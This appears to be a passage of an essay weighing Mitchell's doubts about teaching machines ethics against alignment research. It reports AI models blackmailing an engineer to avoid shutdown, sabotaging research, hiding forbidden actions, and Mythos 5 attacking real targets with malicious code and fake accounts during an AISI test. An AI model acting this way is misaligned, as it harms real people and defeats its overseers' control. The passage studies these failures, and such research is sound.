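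This is a good answer when a machine's choice affects only one person. When people's preferences conflict, Russell accepts that somebody has to make trade-offs, and he gives the example of a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. But adding up utilities relies on a controversial ethical position. Russell also says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them. Nearly everyone would agree, but this is a moral judgment, not a prediction about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a model of one person's preferences depends on someone's assumptions about which of that person's actions were mistakes. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

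Russell's reply narrows Mitchell's question but doesn't fully answer it. The remaining question is mostly about who decides how to weigh people's interests against each other, and better learning methods can't answer that.

### From backflips to kindness

The comparison formula allows the move from backflips to helpfulness or kindness that Brian Christian imagined. A and B can be two written answers instead of two clips, and the question can be which is more helpful.

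AI companies had made this substitution months before Mitchell's essay appeared. In March 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's rankings of answers. A month later, Anthropic described an assistant trained on people's choices of the more helpful reply and, separately, on their judgments about harm. On 15 December 2022, two days after the essay, Anthropic published a method that based the judgments about harm on a short list of written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and a model then applied the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Anthropic has since written a much longer "constitution", which explains how its model Claude should act and why.

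In conversation, this has worked better than Mitchell expected. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a forum post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Its author would probably trust the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of a typical human, though it would be close. (The same author remains very worried about future models.)

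Claude did much worse when it had to act instead of talk. In one test, a fictional company plans to shut down an AI that reads its email, and the emails reveal that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why and concluded that nearly all of the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

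The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
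| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model gained surprisingly little from some 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation. Ana's case may show why. If an AI passes up a chance to blackmail someone, the reason might be that blackmail is wrong, that the AI might get caught, or that it didn't notice the chance. A model trained only on the behaviour could learn any of these reasons. Examples that include the reasoning rule out some of them.

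The advice dialogues are the best evidence for Christian's view because they differ so much from the tests. In the dialogues, the AI only advises a person who has a dilemma, whereas in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the team left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

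Another result supports Mitchell. The team tried using a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer, to pick out the best examples of resisted temptation. This worked even less well than the selection that had reduced misbehaviour to 15%. The team suggests that the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. It had been trained to judge chats, and that training did not work well on these examples. This is close to what Mitchell meant when she called ethical notions "context-dependent".

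Kutasov and colleagues also print some of the model's reasoning from the blackmail test, including a case like the one Mitchell raised about truthfulness. Before the extra training, a typical model called blackmail a grey area and went ahead. After training on the advice dialogues, the model rejected blackmail and then considered telling the company's leaders about the affair. Telling them would have been truthful, but the model decided against it because the affair was private and irrelevant to the decision to shut the model down. The researchers chose the excerpt, so it isn't evidence of how reliable such judgment is, but it shows that a model can sometimes withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy without a rule for that case.

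People still disagree, even within Anthropic, about how far such training carries over to new situations. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team set new priorities partly because Claude and other AI systems had, in some cases, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

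Kutasov and colleagues' successes show that broad generalisation is possible, but their results are mostly compatible with Lindsey's description of what usually happens. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. The team says that its methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and that its audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations.

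*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and a benchmark covering everything people mean by kindness would be much harder to write.

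Christian was therefore right that the method would extend from backflips to helpfulness, though ethical concepts have been harder to teach, as Mitchell predicted, because so much depends on context. Her doubt seems too strong for ordinary conversation, where models now handle many of the subtleties she listed. It is more justified for AI systems that act on their own in unfamiliar situations.

Finding out what a model has learned is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about why it acted as it did. Researchers then have to infer a model's values from its behaviour, the same problem IRL has with people. A model that behaves well in every test might care about honesty, or might only have learned how to behave in tests. Lindsey's team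 is trying to tell these cases apart by examining the activity inside the network.

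## Whether alignment requires machines that understand

Ethical concepts may be hard to teach to machines because machines lack ordinary ones. In her Quanta Magazine essay, Mitchell writes that "an essential first step" towards teaching machines ethical concepts is to enable them to grasp humanlike concepts. She claims that this step is necessary, not that it is sufficient. A machine could know exactly what people mean by kindness and still be unkind, which the essay does not deny.

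Mitchell leaves open the possibility that a machine could be safe at some tasks without humanlike concepts. The Roomba that learned to drive backwards needed a rear bumper sensor, not an understanding of furniture. That kind of repair works when someone can foresee what might go wrong, and Mitchell thinks nobody can do that for kindness and truthfulness.

### What Mitchell means by understanding

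In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), Mitchell had already complained that even the most advanced systems lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts people were trying to teach them. One of her later examples, which the science writer Grace Huckins reported, is a Tesla that stopped in 2021 for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The car could recognise a stop sign but had no concept of a billboard.

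Mitchell explained the problem at more length in an earlier Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). It follows the history of the Winograd schema, a test of common sense that three computer scientists proposed in 2012. In one example, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full, or until "it" is empty, and the machine has to say whether "it" is the bottle or the cup. In a 2016 competition, the winning program got 58% right, hardly better than guessing. By late 2021, language models scored about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly as well as people.

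Mitchell did not accept this as understanding, because many of the sentences allowed shortcuts. Given a sentence in which a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, a model can correctly pick the sports car just because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together. Researchers then collected 44,000 new sentences and threw out those that a simple program could solve. Larger models soon got close to 90% on the rest, against 94% for people. But when a follow-up study gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the models did much worse than people.

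Mitchell concluded that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language can't gain that understanding. The test results show that a model can score well without understanding, but they don't establish her stronger conclusion, because training on text might still produce understanding.

For alignment it helps to keep three abilities apart. Imagine an AI assistant in the office where Ana's colleague is ill:

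- It may answer correctly about what people value, and say that one shouldn't pass on what a colleague has revealed in confidence.
- It may have a concept of confidence that holds up in new cases, and notice that sharing the colleague's calendar, with its hospital appointments, would give the secret away.
- It may act on this, and keep the calendar private.

Mitchell's first step is the robust concept. Correct answers are weak evidence of it, and alignment needs the action as well.

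### Wrong concepts, wrong values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) agree with Mitchell that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had already put this argument in mathematical form, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*.

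Ordinary IRL assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. Rane and colleagues let the machine consider that the person may have a simpler picture of it, which they call a construal. If B is the observed behaviour, R the reward function and C the construal, the machine works out

P(R, C | B) ∝ P(B | R, C) × P(R, C).

Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food place.

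For example, suppose a machine watches Alice make three trips. On one, she can plainly reach the bakery and goes there. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she buys fast food. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite nine times in ten.

| Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Chance of these three trips |
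|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Ordinary IRL uses only the rows marked "yes", which gives a probability of 0.081/0.090 = 90% that Alice prefers fast food. A machine that uses all four rows, and initially treats them as equally likely, gives a probability of 0.909/1.09 = 83% that she prefers the bakery.

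Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with hidden shortcuts. When the traveller didn't know about the shortcuts and so rarely reached the preferred goal, ordinary IRL inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the learner that also inferred the construal identified the right one. They then showed the routes to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred. In that hard case 70% answered correctly, and in the three easier ones 98% or 99% did. So people take account of what others have failed to notice, but not always.

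This is good support for Mitchell's premise in a very simple setting, but the researchers told the machine which misunderstanding to look for. Without some such restriction, the machine would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that any set of wants fits any behaviour. Misjudging a door is also much simpler than having a different idea of what counts as an insult.

The example also suggests a weaker requirement than Mitchell's. The machine had a more accurate picture of the streets than Alice did, and it went wrong because it didn't know what her picture was. It needed a good model of her concepts, but it didn't have to think in them. Mitchell's view may allow for this. In a survey of the debate on whether language models understand, she and Krakauer expect a science of intelligence to give insight into "distinct modes of understanding", each with its own strengths and limits.

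### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it hopeless to code a complete human value into a machine, because a programmer would have to reduce a word like "happiness" to mathematical operations. Language models avoid this difficulty because they learn the word from how people use it. People can then tell the models in plain English what they want.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. MIRI's researchers had written for years about how hard it is to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. GPT-4 wouldn't make that mistake. It gave reasonable answers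 to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, so Barnett thought people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the missing function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

The MIRI side replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agreed that they had said this, but he had evidence that they also expected specifying values to be difficult. In 2016 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A year later he called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language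 as well as GPT-4 so early.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "human values." The term can refer to what people say when asked, which GPT-4 reproduces quite well, or to what they would want after ideal reflection, which nobody knows how to check.

Barnett's argument raises some difficulty for Mitchell, although he wasn't writing about her. Language models now do what the old DWIM command only attempted. Either their good answers come from humanlike concepts, in which case machines have already taken her essential first step, or machines could be taught this much about ethics without it. She can reply that a good answer may rest on a shortcut that will fail in a new case, as with the Winograd schemas. Her research group has since tested whether that is so.

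### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, used puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The team also asked solvers to state the rule in words, and checked by hand whether it used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

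In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the numbers that encoded their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example in the puzzle but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
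| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models in the table received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. With images instead of numbers, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Judging o3 by accuracy alone therefore overestimates its ability with numbers and underestimates it with images.

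The comparison with people isn't quite fair. People saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour codes, and nobody has tested what they would do with the numbers. The team also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. For all three models, most correct answers did not come from unintended or wrong rules. Still, the unintended rules are the same kind of problem as "privacy" and "tact" in Ana's case, where only a new question could show which rule the machine had learned.

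In a November 2026 follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested newer models than Beger and colleagues had. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to models whose weights are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. If it had either grasped a puzzle's rule completely or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. Every model did so in fewer than 24%. Some of the failures may be slips in applying a rule the model had understood, but the gap is large.

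Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, and much less by concepts like "inside and outside". So these models form abstractions that hold across many puzzles, though not mainly the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Coloured grids are also very different from ethics, and models have much more writing about ethics to learn from.

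### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell made the broader case in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. "Jagged" means that an AI system does very well on some problems and fails on others that a person would consider similar. She gives the example of a word problem in which someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit small. Size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. She concludes that whatever models of the world these systems have are "not like ours".

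Some of her examples have aged better than others. The kiwi study tested models that are now about two years old, so it is poor evidence about current ones. She also warns that a model may have seen a test's answers in training. That can't explain new mathematics, such as an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

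Her complaint that AI systems don't know when to be unsure still fits some of the best models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the fault doesn't seem to be inherent to language models.

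### Knowing and caring

Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* explains why it might not help if machines came to understand people as well as people understand each other. A programmer gives a young AI a flawed goal. The AI later becomes intelligent enough to see exactly what the programmer meant, but it still pursues the goal it was given. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares this to the way people can learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to disapprove of birth control.

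Mitchell overlooks this version of the argument. She writes that most discussions of alignment imagine a superintelligence that lacks humanlike common sense. Bensinger's machine has plenty of common sense but no reason to do what the programmer meant.

Forum users raised this point against her after the Munk Debate of June 2023, a public debate in Toronto where she and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI is not an existential threat. One remembered her saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI "would know what we want", and answered that it might know without caring. Another, who was otherwise sceptical of AI risk, agreed that she was wrong about this. If they remembered correctly, she had returned to something like her 2019 claim that common sense would temper a machine's goals. The objection works against that claim but not against the 2022 essay, where she treats understanding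 as a first step and doesn't claim that it is enough.

An incident in July 2026 made the difference between knowing and acting much less hypothetical. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, its unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attempt did no harm.

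The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

The model could clearly give the right answer, but it is harder to say what went wrong after that. During its attacks, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Mitchell could call this a failure of concepts, because someone with a firm grasp of what a real person is would apply it during a task as well as when answering a question. But the reasoning also resembles the excuses people make for something they want to do.

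Mitchell would probably object to talk of what the model wanted. In The Yale Review she writes that a language model has no conception of itself as a self and no desires. She is interested in the view that AI is a cultural technology, more like a library than a person, and she notes that people who picture an agent going "rogue" will call for more aggressive regulation. Her warning about metaphors is fair, but the comparison to a library doesn't account for a system that sets up fake accounts. AISI's definition of alignment also avoids the question of desires, since it requires only that a model reliably act as intended and respect the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 failed by that standard, whatever was going on inside it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.
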